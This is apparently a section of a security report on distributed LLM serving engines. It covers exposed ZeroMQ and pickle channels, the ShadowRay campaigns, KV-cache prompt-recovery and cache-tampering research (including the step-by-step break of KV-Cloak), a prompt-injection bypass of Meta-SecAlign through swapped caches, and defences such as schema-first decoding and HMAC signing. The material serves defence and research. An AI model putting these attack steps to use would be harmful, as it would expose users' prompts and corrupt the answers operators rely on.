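An attacker may also be able to do damage just by connecting. In vLLM 0.5.2 to 0.8.4, the primary host of a multi-node installation opened a ZeroMQ publishing socket on every network interface, and any machine that could connect received the same messages as the secondary hosts. This flaw is CVE-2025-30202. CVE-2025-30165 affects the receiving end of the same broadcast.

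The socket carried only metadata about the tensors, which travelled through torch.distributed. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2016* (2026) describes this metadata as useless to an attacker. That seems fair, although the tensors' shapes might show an observer how many tokens the engine was processing.

The larger risk was denial of service. ZeroMQ keeps a separate queue of outgoing messages for each subscriber. A client that connected many times and never read its messages could slow or block the publisher, which the secondaries depend on for their work. The flaw's score of 7.5 reflects only this loss of availability, although the entry's title is about data exposure.

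vLLM opened the socket on every multi-node installation but used it only for tensor parallelism across hosts. An operator who followed the usual advice and kept tensor parallelism inside each node therefore had an exposed port that did nothing. The port number was random, too, so a firewall rule had to list the machines allowed to connect instead of blocking one known port. Version 0.8.5 fixed the flaw.

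The memory-exhaustion flaw in the `/distserve/connection_warmup` route of LMDeploy's proxy, mentioned earlier, is CVE-2026-137657 and affects versions 0.9.0 to 0.18.0. OffSeq also lists a CVSS 4.0 score of 8.7, with availability as the only impact. An attacker can't read or change anything this way, but a proxy that runs out of memory can't pass requests to the workers, so functioning GPUs may sit idle.

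The route lacks a limit on connections. Its name suggests that it prepares connections between prefill and decode workers before traffic arrives. With 4 prefill and 8 decode workers there are only 32 possible pairs, so a proxy could reuse existing connections and refuse any request that would exceed that number. Receivers of tensors can set a similar limit by comparing a message's declared size with the largest they expect before they reserve memory for it. When a message fails such a check, the receiver should drop it or close that one connection. If the receiver instead stops the whole process, as the assertion in llama.cpp does, an attacker can shut down the server by sending a message that fails the check.

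## What does a KV cache reveal or change if it is intercepted?

An attacker who can read the traffic between two nodes, or a node's memory through a flaw like Mooncake's, may obtain KV cache blocks. Someone with the model's weights can often reconstruct the user's prompt word for word from these numerical blocks. An attacker who can also overwrite the blocks can change the model's answer without altering the prompt. Researchers have demonstrated both attacks on caches they already held, so these studies show what an attacker gains from a cache but not how easy it is to capture one.

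### Why keys and values carry the prompt

A token enters each layer of the model as a vector x, called its hidden state. The layer multiplies x by fixed weight matrices to get the token's key and value:

k = R W_K x and v = W_V x

R is a rotation that depends only on the token's position, so anyone can undo it. In the first layer, x is the token's entry in the model's embedding table after a standard normalisation. The value vector therefore depends only on the token, and an attacker with the weights can compute it for every token in the vocabulary and use the results as a dictionary. In later layers, x also depends on the earlier tokens, so the attacker has to work from left to right and run the model on the tokens found so far.

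Suppose a toy model uses vectors of two numbers, and the rows of W_V are (2, 1) and (0, 1). The attacker has captured the value vector (1.01, 0.98) and tests three candidates:

| Candidate | x | W_V x | Distance from the captured vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | 1.39 |
| dog | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 0.02 |
| car | (0.8, 0.6) | (2.2, 0.6) | 1.25 |

The token is "dog", and the small remaining distance comes from rounding. The attacker could also have solved the equation for x, which gives (0.015, 0.98), close to the entry for "dog". Solving for x works only because W_V is square and invertible. If W_V had only its first row, the captured value would be the single number 1.01, and infinitely many vectors x would fit it. Testing candidates would still work, because the three tokens would give 2, 1 and 2.2.

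Many recent models save memory by storing fewer numbers in the KV cache. In older models, which use multi-head attention, every attention head has its own keys and values. Grouped-query attention lets several heads share them, so Llama 3.1 8B reduces a hidden state of 4,096 numbers to a value vector of 1,024. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention stores a compressed vector instead of the full keys and values. Both designs generally resist inversion, but they don't prevent an attacker from testing guesses at the input text.

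### Recovering prompts from a captured cache

Luo, Shao and colleagues (2025) tested three attacks in *Shadow in the Cache*, presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026. Their attacker is the inference service's provider. The service processes prompts in a trusted execution environment, a part of the machine that the hardware isolates even from its operator, but keeps the large KV cache outside it for speed. The attacker therefore has the cache and the model's weights, but can't see the calculations inside the GPU.

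The inversion attack solves for x as in the toy example. It is useful only on the first layer because later hidden states mix in information from other tokens.

For each position in the prompt, the collision attack uses the attacker's own copy of the model to compute the key that each candidate token would produce after the tokens already recovered. It looks for the candidate whose key is closest to the captured one. To save time, the attacker tries likely tokens first, in batches of 256, and stops at the first one whose distance from the captured key is more than three standard deviations below the batch average. A wrong token passes this test about 0.13% of the time, so if the right token is 64th in the order, the search has about a 92% chance of reaching it. One mistake can spoil the rest of the recovered prompt, because every later comparison then uses the wrong context. An attacker who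 can send their own prompts and see the resulting caches can measure the typical distances and choose a better threshold.

The injection attack loads the whole stolen cache into the model and adds an instruction such as "Repeat the previous content." It needs the cache of every layer, while a collision attack needs the cache of only one. For the 8,000-token prompt in the Llama 3.1 70B example, one layer's cache is 33 MB of the 2.6 GB total.

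Luo and colleagues ran the attacks on seven models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using 1,000 samples from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The table gives BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning. Identical texts score 1. The ranges cover the first, middle and last layers.

| Target model | Inversion, first layer | Collision | Collision with measured threshold | Injection |
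|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B (multi-head attention) | 1.00 | 0.45–0.77 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.00 | 0.79–0.89 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.06 | 0.67–0.82 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.65–0.87 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.23 | 0.55–0.92 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.42 |
| Fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, attacked with the base model's weights | 0.08 | 0.49–0.64 | 0.26–0.89 | 0.61 |
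| LLaMA-2-7B, attacked with LLaMA-7B's weights | 0.07 | 0.06–0.07 | 0.06–0.08 | 0.09 |

Llama 3.2 1B is an exception because inversion succeeded even though the model uses grouped-query attention. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the high rank of its projection relative to the size of its hidden state. That can't be the whole explanation, because the 1B model keeps 512 of 2,048 numbers, while the 3B model, which resisted inversion, keeps a larger share (1,024 of 3,072). None of the tested models uses multi-head latent attention, so only a mathematical argument supports the claim that it resists inversion.

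The last two rows show that the attacks depend heavily on which weights the attacker has. An operator can't count on fine-tuning a public model to hide prompts, since an attacker with the base model's weights recovered most of the text from the first layer. An attacker with the weights of a separately trained model recovered nothing useful. The attacks are also fast. On Llama 3.2 1B, a collision attack took 5.06 seconds on average, and limiting the search to the most likely eighth of the vocabulary cut this to 2.17 seconds with little loss of accuracy.

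### KV-Cloak and the attack that broke it

As a defence, Luo and colleagues proposed KV-Cloak, which disguises each cache block before it leaves the protected environment:

K′ = S P (K + A) M

K holds the block's keys, one token per row. The same method applies to the values. M mixes the numbers within each row, and S mixes the rows. P shuffles the rows into a different random order for each block. A adds unusually large numbers, which the receiver uses to work out the shuffle and then remove A. The receiver doesn't have to restore the original order, because the keys already encode the tokens' positions.

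KV-Cloak reduced the scores of all three attacks to below 0.1 without changing the models' accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Adding random noise instead worked much worse. On Llama 3.2 1B, noise that cut the MMLU score from 0.335 to 0.262 still let the collision attack with a measured threshold recover nearly everything.

KV-Cloak took 15.41 ms per gigabyte, compared with 3,020.9 ms for the standard cipher AES, or 40 ms compared with 7.9 seconds for the 2.6 GB cache. But the AES figure is only 0.33 GB/s, and a single processor core with built-in AES instructions can usually encrypt several gigabytes per second. The measurement used a serial PyTorch prototype, so it is weak evidence that encryption is too slow for KV caches.

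In November 2026, Yi, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When Shuffling Fails*, broke KV-Cloak. Its designers had relied on the number of possible shuffles, which for 16 rows is 16!, or about 21 trillion. The attack avoids having to guess the shuffle:

1. The attacker sends a prompt that repeats one token many times. Within a block, all 16 value vectors in the first layer are then identical, so shuffling them changes nothing.
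2. Only the row that A marked with large numbers still moves. The attacker therefore sees just 16 different disguised blocks.
3. Subtracting one of these blocks from another cancels the repeated token and exposes the effect of A and S. The attacker knows the repeated token's true value vector and can use it to work out M.
4. The attacker removes the disguise from other users' blocks and looks up each row in the dictionary of tokens.

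A prompt of 2,048 tokens was enough for the first three steps in all 100 trials. Yi and colleagues then recovered every token in the complete blocks of 3,000 real prompts, on eleven models, but not the order of the tokens within each block. A language model that guessed the order put 29% of the tokens in the right place and reconstructed only one of 602 prompts exactly.

An attacker often doesn't need to know the order of the tokens. In another test, the attacker knew the text around a secret, such as a password or card number, and had a list of 100 candidates. Using the recovered tokens, the attacker identified the right one 97.5% of the time. Real attackers will rarely have such a short list, but they might when the secret is, for example, the name of one of a company's customers.

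The attack works only if KV-Cloak processes the attacker's and victim's prompts with the same secrets S, M and A, and the attacker can read both sets of disguised blocks. When Yi and colleagues changed the secrets, recovery dropped to 0.4% until they repeated the attack's first three steps. KV-Cloak's developers have confirmed the flaw.

Yi and colleagues propose authenticated encryption instead, which hides the data and also detects changes to it. Their prototype, VeilKV, took 103 to 555 ms to protect prompts of up to 767 tokens, compared with about 33 ms for KV-Cloak. Part of VeilKV's delay comes from copying the cache to the main processor for encryption. Encrypting the link rather than the individual blocks avoids some of this work (see "How can the network between the machines be closed and encrypted?").

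### Caches passed between different models

Normally, only the model that computed a cache can use it. Some newer systems translate the cache for another model with a learned function called a mapper, so that a large model can continue from a prompt that a smaller one has processed. *Latent-in-the-Middle* (Baser, Jain and colleagues, 2026) mainly studies how this translation affects the receiving model's safety training, but it also measures what an eavesdropper could recover from a translated cache.

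The eavesdropper sees the cache in transit or in storage and knows only the receiving model, whose weights are public. The attack looks up each first-layer key and value in a dictionary, as described above. The test data were 500 invented records, such as medical forms and bank disputes, each with ten private fields. A field counted as recovered only if the attack reproduced it exactly.

With the default mapper for a pair of Qwen3 models, the attack recovered 94.6% of the tokens and all ten fields of every record. With the less accurate mappers for the Llama models, it recovered 79% to 94% of the tokens, including most names and diagnoses, but missed most strings of digits.

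Leaving out the first layer wouldn't prevent token recovery. Small decoders trained on public text still recovered 51% to 86% of the tokens from deeper layers of the translated Qwen caches. Baser and colleagues point out that a useful mapper has to reproduce the receiving model's own first-layer vectors, which identify the tokens.

### Changing the answer

*Whose Narrative is it Anyway?* (Ganesh, Iyer and Sankar Ananthan, 2025) introduces an attack called history swapping, in which the attacker can read and write the cache in storage or in transit but can't change the prompt or the weights. In the tests, the attacker first ran a Qwen3 model on a prompt about the life of a star and saved the cache. Then, while the same model was answering a question about making espresso, the attacker overwrote the most recent part of the espresso cache with a piece of the star cache of the same length.

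Ganesh and colleagues tried 324 combinations of four models, three answer lengths, three swap times, three amounts of overwritten text and different sets of layers. The topic clearly shifted in 64 runs, all of which swapped every layer. Judging by the design, about 108 runs swapped every layer, so the success rate for complete swaps would be near 60%. Swapping a quarter of the layers never changed the topic, though it sometimes disturbed details such as the numbering of a list.

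The results were hard to predict. In one series with the 8-billion-parameter model, overwriting 75% of the cache switched the topic from coffee to stars at once, though the output still ended with a table about espresso. Overwriting 50% made the model repeat itself until it ran out of tokens. After a 25% overwrite, it wrote about coffee for another 800 tokens before turning to stars. The experiment used a single pair of topics, and the attacker steered only the general subject, so it doesn't show that an attacker could insert a particular false statement.

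An attacker might also replace a whole cache with one that another model computed from the same prompt. Baser and colleagues tested something close to this with Meta-SecAlign-8B, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to ignore instructions planted in documents. When Meta-SecAlign read the documents itself, it followed 0.4% of the planted instructions. When the ordinary Llama model did the prefill and Meta-SecAlign continued from Llama's cache, the rate rose to 31.9%. Whoever controls the prefill node can therefore remove much of the protection that the operator expects from the decode node.

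Much smaller changes can also go unnoticed. When requests begin with the same text, such as a system prompt, vLLM stores the cache blocks for that text once and reuses them. Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems*, used software to flip single bits in these shared blocks. For 13 of the 16 bit positions in a number, the answers almost always stayed coherent, although many differed from the originals. In one case, "Helium" became "Oxygen" in a list of examples. The damage affected only requests that shared the altered block, but it lasted as long as the block stayed in the cache.

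### Which flaws would give this access

The studies start from an attacker who already has the cache. Several flaws and weaknesses described earlier could provide it:

| Way in | Reading caches | Changing caches |
|---|---|---|
| Mooncake before 0.3.13 (CVE-2026-103764) | Yes, along with the rest of the process's memory | Yes |
| RDMA key and an accepted connection | Yes, within the registered region | Yes, if the region allows remote writes |
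| Position on an unencrypted link | Yes | Yes, if the attacker can intercept and replace traffic |
| Pickle flaw in an LMCache server (CVE-2026-105192) | Yes, including stored caches from many requests | Yes |
| Pickle flaw on a prefill or decode node | Yes, but the prompt itself is usually there too | Yes |
| Open vLLM broadcast (CVE-2025-30202) | No, only metadata | No |

Recovering prompts from caches is most useful to attackers who can reach a data channel or a cache store but not the engine, because someone who runs code on a prefill node can usually read the prompt directly. To recover a prompt from a cache, the attacker must also identify the model, which is easy if the operator advertises it, and get its weights, which are public for many models served with these engines.

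Some attacks on cached state still work when the network between nodes is closed. Timing attacks can reveal whether another user's prompt is in a shared cache. In *HIJACKKV*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered other users' answers by sending only ordinary requests.

### Detecting altered blocks

vLLM identifies a cached block by a hash, a short fingerprint, of its tokens and those before it. The hash doesn't cover the keys and values, so it stays the same when someone changes them. Yamamoto and Matsuura suggest storing a checksum of the numbers as well and verifying it whenever the engine reuses the block. In their tests, this caught every single-bit change and hardly slowed the engine. But it doesn't protect a block that someone altered before the engine computed the checksum, for example on the way from the prefill node. A deliberate attacker could also replace an unkeyed checksum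 together with the data.

The receiver can detect deliberate changes only if the sender computes the code with a secret key, as in an HMAC. VeilKV's authenticated encryption includes such a check, which rejected all 493,640 altered or mislabelled inputs that Yi and colleagues tried. *KVMARK* (2026) describes a keyed watermark for caches that agents pass to one another. The sending agent embeds the watermark by making small changes to the cache's keys and values. Before the next agent uses the cache, a verification module run by the system's defender scores how well the watermark has survived, and a low score suggests tampering. The watermark check relies on a threshold, whereas an HMAC detects any change, however small.

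*KVGuard* (2026) keeps a record of the state of each cache block in vLLM and SGLang and checks reads, writes and transfers against it. This can catch an engine that reads a block before anything has written to it. The record doesn't appear to cover the values stored in a block, so false data written to the right block at the right time would probably pass the checks.

A keyed code must also cover the request a block belongs to, not just the block's numbers. Otherwise, an attacker could replace the block with a genuine one from another request, and the code would still be valid. VeilKV ties each private block to its owner, request and key version, and rejects any request identifier it has seen before.

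Authentication codes don't help if the attacker controls the prefill node, which holds the key and can produce valid codes for false caches. To detect false caches, an operator could recompute the caches for a random sample of prompts on another machine and compare the results, allowing for small rounding differences.

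## How exposed are these ports, and have they been attacked?

In 2025, Oligo Security found thousands of ZeroMQ sockets on the public internet, but nobody seems to have published how many belong to serving engines. In at least two large campaigns, attackers have taken over exposed clusters that run Ray, the framework vLLM can use to start workers on other machines. No attack through the engines' own pickle or memory flaws seems to have been publicly confirmed, although such an attack would be hard to notice.

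### What a search for ZeroMQ can count

When two programs connect over ZeroMQ, each sends a greeting that begins with a fixed pattern of bytes. Oligo Security searched for machines that return this pattern and found "thousands", which were communicating without encryption. Oligo says some were clearly production inference servers, but it doesn't give an exact total, say how many were inference servers or explain how it recognised them.

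The greeting shows only that a port uses ZeroMQ. Jupyter notebooks and Salt, a tool for administering servers, also use ZeroMQ, and they normally encode messages as JSON and msgpack, respectively, rather than pickle. A scanner that continues the handshake can learn the socket type and whether it uses ZeroMQ's built-in encryption, but not how the program handles messages. To find out whether the program unpickles them, a researcher would have to send a pickle that calls a function, which means running code on someone else's machine.

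The search also misses many vulnerable channels. LMDeploy's engine initiated the dangerous connection, LightLLM's WebSockets look like ordinary web traffic, and a TCPStore uses PyTorch's own protocol. Machines on private networks don't appear in an internet scan, although an attacker who has broken into one node can reach them. Oligo's figure is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the number of vulnerable engines.

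Random port numbers make counting even harder, because a scanner has to try all 65,535 TCP ports on each machine. Censys, a company that scans the internet, does this, and its *Ollama Drama* reports that over a quarter of the servers running Ollama, a popular program for hosting language models, did not use the default port.

### Counts of public model servers

The larger published counts cover HTTP interfaces meant for users. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025) analysed 320,012 exposed endpoints and found many running vLLM, ComfyUI or Jan, often with default settings. That total is too broad for this question because it includes ComfyUI, which is mainly for generating images, and it doesn't show how many of the machines had internal ports open. Some probably did, because even a single-machine vLLM server can open a TCPStore on every network interface, and an operator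 who leaves the HTTP port unprotected may not have firewalled the other ports either.

Results also depend on how much evidence a scan requires. Censys identified about 10,600 Ollama servers with high confidence, but only 1,500 answered at least one of two test prompts. Cisco's *Detecting Exposed LLM Servers* describes a search that starts from default ports, although a service on port 8000 could be vLLM, llama.cpp or LangChain. *Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery* (2026) required evidence from both the application and the model before it counted a server. It confirmed a single Ollama instance, but most of the devices it scanned were routers and gateways, where few people would run a model.

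Cisco searched for llama.cpp on its web ports, 8000 and 8080, but not on port 50052, where the vulnerable RPC server listens. There appears to be no public count of exposed llama.cpp RPC servers or exposed vLLM NIXL handshake ports.

### ShadowRay, 2023 to 2024

Ray's dashboard for managing a cluster uses port 8265. The dashboard includes the Jobs API, an HTTP interface through which users submit programs for the cluster to run. Its developers intended it for a cluster's own users, but it had no authorisation, so anyone who could reach the port could submit a job.

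In March 2024, Oligo Security's *ShadowRay* described attackers who had been breaking into Ray clusters through exposed dashboards. Oligo found hundreds of compromised clusters, containing thousands of servers in total. Many operators had exposed the dashboard by following examples such as Ray's own Kubernetes guide, which encouraged them to make it listen on 0.0.0.0.

The attackers mainly installed cryptocurrency miners. They also copied password hashes and opened reverse shells, which are connections from the victim's machine to the attacker's that let the attacker run commands on the victim's machine. The clusters held production database passwords, SSH keys and access tokens for services such as OpenAI, Slack and Stripe. Oligo showed that the attackers could reach these credentials, but not that they used each of them.

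Oligo estimated that the machines that might have been compromised were worth almost a billion dollars. It extrapolated this figure from cloud prices and the clusters it had seen, so the figure is weak evidence of actual losses. The oldest reverse shell dated from 5 September 2023, before researchers disclosed the flaw (CVE-2023-48022). MITRE's *ShadowRay* (2024), an entry in a public catalogue of attack campaigns, gives the same starting month, but it cites only one source, so it doesn't independently confirm the date.

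Ray's developers dispute that the missing authorisation is a vulnerability. They say Ray is not meant for use outside a strictly controlled network, according to the CVE text reproduced in Exploit Intel's *CVE-2023-48022*. PyTorch's developers defend their distributed features in the same way. Hundreds of clusters have been taken over, which is strong evidence that documenting this restriction doesn't stop operators from breaking it. According to Oligo, the dispute also kept some scanners from warning operators, because many scanners ignore disputed CVE entries.

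### The second campaign

Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025), in *ShadowRay 2.0*, described new attackers using the same entry point. The campaign may have begun in September 2024, and Oligo, where both work, identified it in early November 2025. It ran in several stages:

1. The attackers submitted a small job to many Ray dashboards. It told the machine to contact an address they could monitor, so each vulnerable cluster identified itself.
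2. They sent a second job that measured the cluster's processors and GPUs and claimed about 60% of them, leaving enough free to avoid attention.
3. Through Ray's own scheduler, they ran their program on every node. They needed no further flaw to move between machines.
4. A scheduled task downloaded the latest version of their program every 15 minutes.
5. The compromised clusters searched for other open dashboards and attacked them.

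The attackers again mined cryptocurrency, and they hid the miners so that Ray's dashboard showed 0% GPU use on machines whose GPUs were busy. They also took database credentials and used some machines for denial-of-service attacks. One cluster had more than 1,000 active nodes, which would cost over $3 million a year to rent. A server elsewhere gave access to 240 GB of compressed source code, models and datasets. GitLab removed the account that distributed the malware on 5 November, and the attackers had moved to GitHub by 10 November. When GitHub blocked them on 17 November, they opened a new account within two hours.

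Lumelsky and Elbaz count more than 200,000 exposed Ray servers in one part of their report and more than 230,000 in another. These counts cover servers visible on the internet, including some honeypots, which are decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers. The report gives no total for compromised machines. It also describes the growth since 2024 inconsistently, as both a rise from a few thousand and a tenfold increase. The number of exposed servers has probably risen a lot, but many of the new ones may be honeypots that researchers set up in response to publicity about the first campaign.

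### A second Ray flaw, reached through a browser

On 17 August 2026, CISA added another Ray flaw, CVE-2025-62593, to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers have used. The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch* reports that federal agencies had until 20 August to fix it or stop using the software. TWCERT/CC's *8/17至8/23 Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog(KEV)週報*, a weekly digest from Taiwan's computer emergency team, also lists the flaw.

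The attack uses DNS rebinding against a developer who runs Ray locally and opens a malicious web page or sees a compromised advertisement. The page's domain name first points to the attacker's server. The attacker then changes the address record so that the name points to the developer's own machine. The browser still treats both as the same site, so the page's script can send commands to the local Ray service.

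To block requests from browsers, Ray checked whether the User-Agent header, which identifies the program making a request, began with "Mozilla". Attackers could bypass this check in Firefox and Safari, according to SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution* (2026). A service that listens only on localhost can therefore still be attacked from outside if it accepts HTTP requests without authentication.

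Ray 2.52.0 fixes this flaw and introduces token authentication. Operators have to turn authentication on, so upgrading alone doesn't close the route that the ShadowRay attackers used.

### Has anyone exploited the engines' own flaws?

CISA adds an assessment of exploitation to many CVE records. The assessment is "none" for CVE-2025-32444, the second Mooncake flaw in vLLM, and for CVE-2025-30165, the flaw that lets a compromised primary host attack the secondaries. But CISA made the first assessment about 13 hours after the record was published and the second only 29 minutes after, so neither covers any later exploitation.

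The other evidence has similar limits. When Orca Security published the SGLang flaws in March 2026, it knew of no attacks using them. In mid-2026, the vulnerability aggregator CVEFeed listed no vLLM flaws that CISA had marked as exploited, but its vLLM page covered only four CVEs and left out both Mooncake flaws. CISA's *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog* had no vLLM entry in 2025. It lists only flaws with CVE numbers, so attacks on a flaw without one, such as Sarathi-Serve's, wouldn't appear there.

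Attacks on these sockets would also be harder to discover than ShadowRay. Ray's dashboard keeps a history of submitted jobs, where Oligo's researchers could read the attackers' commands. A ZeroMQ socket normally keeps no record of the messages it receives, and an attacker needs to send only one. The lack of confirmed cases therefore doesn't prove that nobody has tried.

### Attacks on public gateways

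Attackers have also broken into AI systems through interfaces that operators meant to expose. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes attacks on LiteLLM, a gateway that forwards requests to different models. The attackers stole credentials and installed cryptocurrency miners.

On 2 September 2026, CISA added flaws in LiteLLM, the workflow tool Kestra and the web framework Starlette to its catalogue of exploited flaws, as eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports. vLLM's HTTP server is built on Starlette, as Forkast points out, but so are many other programs, so the entry doesn't show that anyone attacked a vLLM server.

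### How to read the severity scores

vLLM's flaws score from 8.0 to 10.0, although each flaw gives an attacker full control of a machine. In all four rows below, the attack is also rated as easy and as requiring no action from a user.

| Flaw and scorer | Attacker's position | Privileges needed | Scope | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-32444, vLLM's advisory | Any network | None | Changed | 10.0 |
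| CVE-2025-32444, NVD | Any network | None | Unchanged | 9.8 |
| CVE-2025-29783, vLLM's advisory | Adjacent | Low | Changed | 9.0 |
| CVE-2025-30165, vLLM's advisory | Adjacent | Low | Unchanged | 8.0 |

NVD and vLLM's maintainers agree about network access for CVE-2025-32444 but disagree about scope. Scope is "changed" if the attack crosses from the vulnerable program into something under a different security authority. A changed scope raises the impact part of the score slightly and multiplies the total by 1.08, with a cap at 10. NVD rated the scope unchanged, which seems to fit vLLM's own documentation better, since a group of machines that may do anything to one another is arguably a single authority. The two scores differ by 0.2, which shouldn't affect what an operator does.

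Network access does explain the gap between the two Mooncake flaws. For the earlier one, CVE-2025-29783, the advisory assumes an attacker who is already on the local network with some privileges, which lowers the score from 10.0 to 9.0. CVE-2025-30165 has the same two restrictions and an unchanged scope. In version 3.1 of CVSS, the exploitability part is

8.22 × position × difficulty × privileges × user interaction.

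The factor for the attacker's position is 0.85 if they can be on any network, 0.62 if they must be on an adjacent one, and 0.55 if they must be on the machine itself. For CVE-2025-30165, the product of all the factors is 2.07. Adding the impact score of 5.87 gives 7.94, which rounds up to 8.0. The score would be 8.8 if the attacker could be on any network, and 9.8 if they also needed no privileges.

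Base scores such as the 9.8 for SGLang's image and video broker, or for LMCache, describe an installation in which the vulnerable feature is running and other machines can reach it. CVSS lets operators recalculate a score for their own network. For the SGLang broker, changing only the attacker's position gives these results:

| Who can connect to the broker | Score |
|---|---|
| Anyone on the internet | 9.8 |
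| Machines on the cluster's network | 8.8 |
| Programs on the same machine | 8.4 |
| Nobody, because the feature is off | Not exposed |

The CVSS score is only 1.4 lower in the third row than in the first, although there are far fewer possible attackers. CVSS measures severity and is a poor guide to how likely an attack is.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the chance that someone will try to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. The aggregator vuln.today lists 1.31% for CVE-2025-30165. EPSS is trained largely on attacks that security sensors detect, so its estimate may be too low for a flaw that attackers would use inside a cluster after breaking in some other way. For a particular installation, it's more useful to check whether the affected feature is on and which machines can reach its port.

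## How can an engine receive messages safely?

Suppose a decode node tells a prefill node that it has finished reading the cache of request r17, so the prefill node can free blocks 512 to 514. If the prefill node unpickles this message, the sender can run code on that node. Developers have fixed such channels in two main ways. Some changed the format so that a message can carry only data, but strangers can still free another user's blocks. Others made the receiver check a signature before unpickling, which rejects messages from strangers but still lets anyone with the key run code.

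### Replacing pickle

Llama Stack and LMDeploy now use JSON, while Max Server and LMCache 0.5.6 use msgpack. These formats carry only data, so they protect the receiver even from a compromised node inside the cluster. However, they don't hide the messages or identify their sender.

Most of the work is converting objects that JSON and msgpack can't represent. Chocapikk's *Fix unsafe pickle deserialization in gRPC PolicyServer (CVE-2026-26210)* (2026) proposes a repair for KTransformers. Its first draft switched the scheduler's messages to JSON and replaced any unsupported object with placeholder text. An automated reviewer pointed out that the scheduler needs those objects, so it would have failed when it received the text. The revised version went back to pickle for those objects, with a signature and a list of permitted types. For the KV cache, it used safetensors, a format that holds only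 tensors.

vLLM has a similar mixture in an interface for loading new weights from a training program. vLLM's *IPC Engine* page shows that the request gives each tensor's name, number type and shape as plain fields but still contains a pickled GPU handle. The server refuses the pickle unless the operator sets `VLLM_ALLOW_INSECURE_SERIALIZATION=1`. This default is safe, but a training program that needs the interface gives the operator a reason to change it.

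SGLang's developers disagreed about which fix to use. In *fix(security): replace unsafe pickle.loads with SafeUnpickler for CVE-2026-3989* (2026), the contributor, zwang86, preferred msgpack because it would make running code impossible. A reviewer, kpham-sgl, preferred signatures because they could also protect the project's other calls to `recv_pyobj()` without a new format for each. The version merged on 27 March 2026 covered only a script that replays saved requests from a file, and they left the network sockets for later changes.

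CERT/CC doesn't describe how SGLang 0.5.10, the listed fix, repaired the two socket flaws, and the only pull request it links to didn't change the sockets. The release may contain a separate repair, which operators should check for by searching the installed `scheduler_client.py` and `encode_receiver.py` for `pickle.loads` and `recv_pyobj`. The image and video scheduler's socket needs an even later version, since releasealert.dev's *CVE History* lists it as vulnerable up to 0.5.12.

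### Schema-first decoding

A data-only format still lets a sender choose the size and structure of a message. In schema-first decoding, the receiver decides beforehand what it will accept, and checks each message against that before it allocates memory or builds an object. For a message that carries a tensor, the steps are:

1. Reject the message if it exceeds a size limit. ZeroMQ has no limit by default, but its `ZMQ_MAXMSGSIZE` option makes it disconnect a peer that sends too much.
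2. Decode the short header into one expected type, with named fields and no others.
3. Look up the number type in a fixed list.
4. Check the number of dimensions and the range of each one, then calculate how many bytes the tensor should occupy.
5. Compare that number with the length of the attached data.
6. Allocate the memory and copy the data.

The order matters because a header of a few dozen bytes can declare a tensor of 100,000 by 100,000 numbers, which would take 20 GB at two bytes per number. A receiver that allocated that memory before step 5 could run out of memory even if the sender had attached no data.

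SGLang's contributor guide now recommends msgpack or JSON and links to msgspec, a Python library that combines decoding with type checks. With msgspec, a receiver for the example message could look like this:

```python
class FreeBlocks(msgspec.Struct, forbid_unknown_fields=True):
    request_id: str
    first_block: int
    last_block: int

message = msgspec.msgpack.decode(data, type=FreeBlocks)
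```

If `first_block` contains text, decoding fails and the program gets no object. msgspec checks values against the type annotations, whereas Python ignored the annotation in LMDeploy's old code. msgspec can't check whether block 512 belongs to r17, so the engine has to do that using its own records.

### Signing messages with HMAC

NVIDIA kept pickle in TensorRT-LLM but had the receiver verify each message's HMAC, or keyed code. For a secret key K and a message m,

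HMAC(K, m) = H((K₀ ⊕ opad) ‖ H((K₀ ⊕ ipad) ‖ m)).

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and K₀ is the key padded with zeros to the length of one hash block, which is 64 bytes for SHA-256. The sign ⊕ means bitwise exclusive or, and ‖ joins two strings of bytes. The constants ipad and opad repeat the bytes 0x36 and 0x5C respectively. The outer hash prevents an attacker from forging a code by extending a message. If the code were a single SHA-256 hash of the key followed by the message, an attacker who saw one valid code could extend the message and calculate a valid code for the longer version.

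To use the code safely, the receiver has to follow this order:

1. Read the raw bytes with `recv()`, not `recv_pyobj()`.
2. Separate the sender's code from the message.
3. Compute the expected code with its own copy of the key.
4. Compare the two codes and discard the message if they differ.
5. Decode the message.

For step 4, Python's documentation recommends `compare_digest()` instead of `==`. An ordinary comparison may stop at the first byte that differs, so its duration could help an attacker guess a valid code byte by byte.

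The authentication code must also cover everything the receiver uses. In the first draft of the KTransformers repair, one side signed a message together with its tensor data, but the receiver verified only the message. The automated reviewer warned that this could make valid messages fail verification or let changes to the tensor go unnoticed.

Hashing the 2.6 GB cache from the earlier example would take 1.3 seconds on a processor core that hashes 2 GB/s, so it makes more sense to sign only the short control messages and protect the bulk data another way.

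#### Giving every worker the key

The sender and receiver need the same key to exchange signed messages. Superjomn (2025), who extended TensorRT-LLM's signing to its RPC channel, had the main process generate a random 32-byte key at start-up and include it in each worker's settings. For workers started through MPI, a standard for running cooperating processes on several machines, TensorRT-LLM reads the key from an environment variable.

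Both methods rely on the channel used to start the workers. If Ray starts them over an unencrypted connection, an eavesdropper could copy the key along with the other settings. A key in an environment variable is exposed in the same way as the access tokens that vLLM copies to its workers, and child processes inherit the variable.

In the first draft for KTransformers, each process generated its own random key unless the operator supplied one, so the main process and the scheduler would have rejected each other's messages. The revised version generates one key and shares it through the environment.

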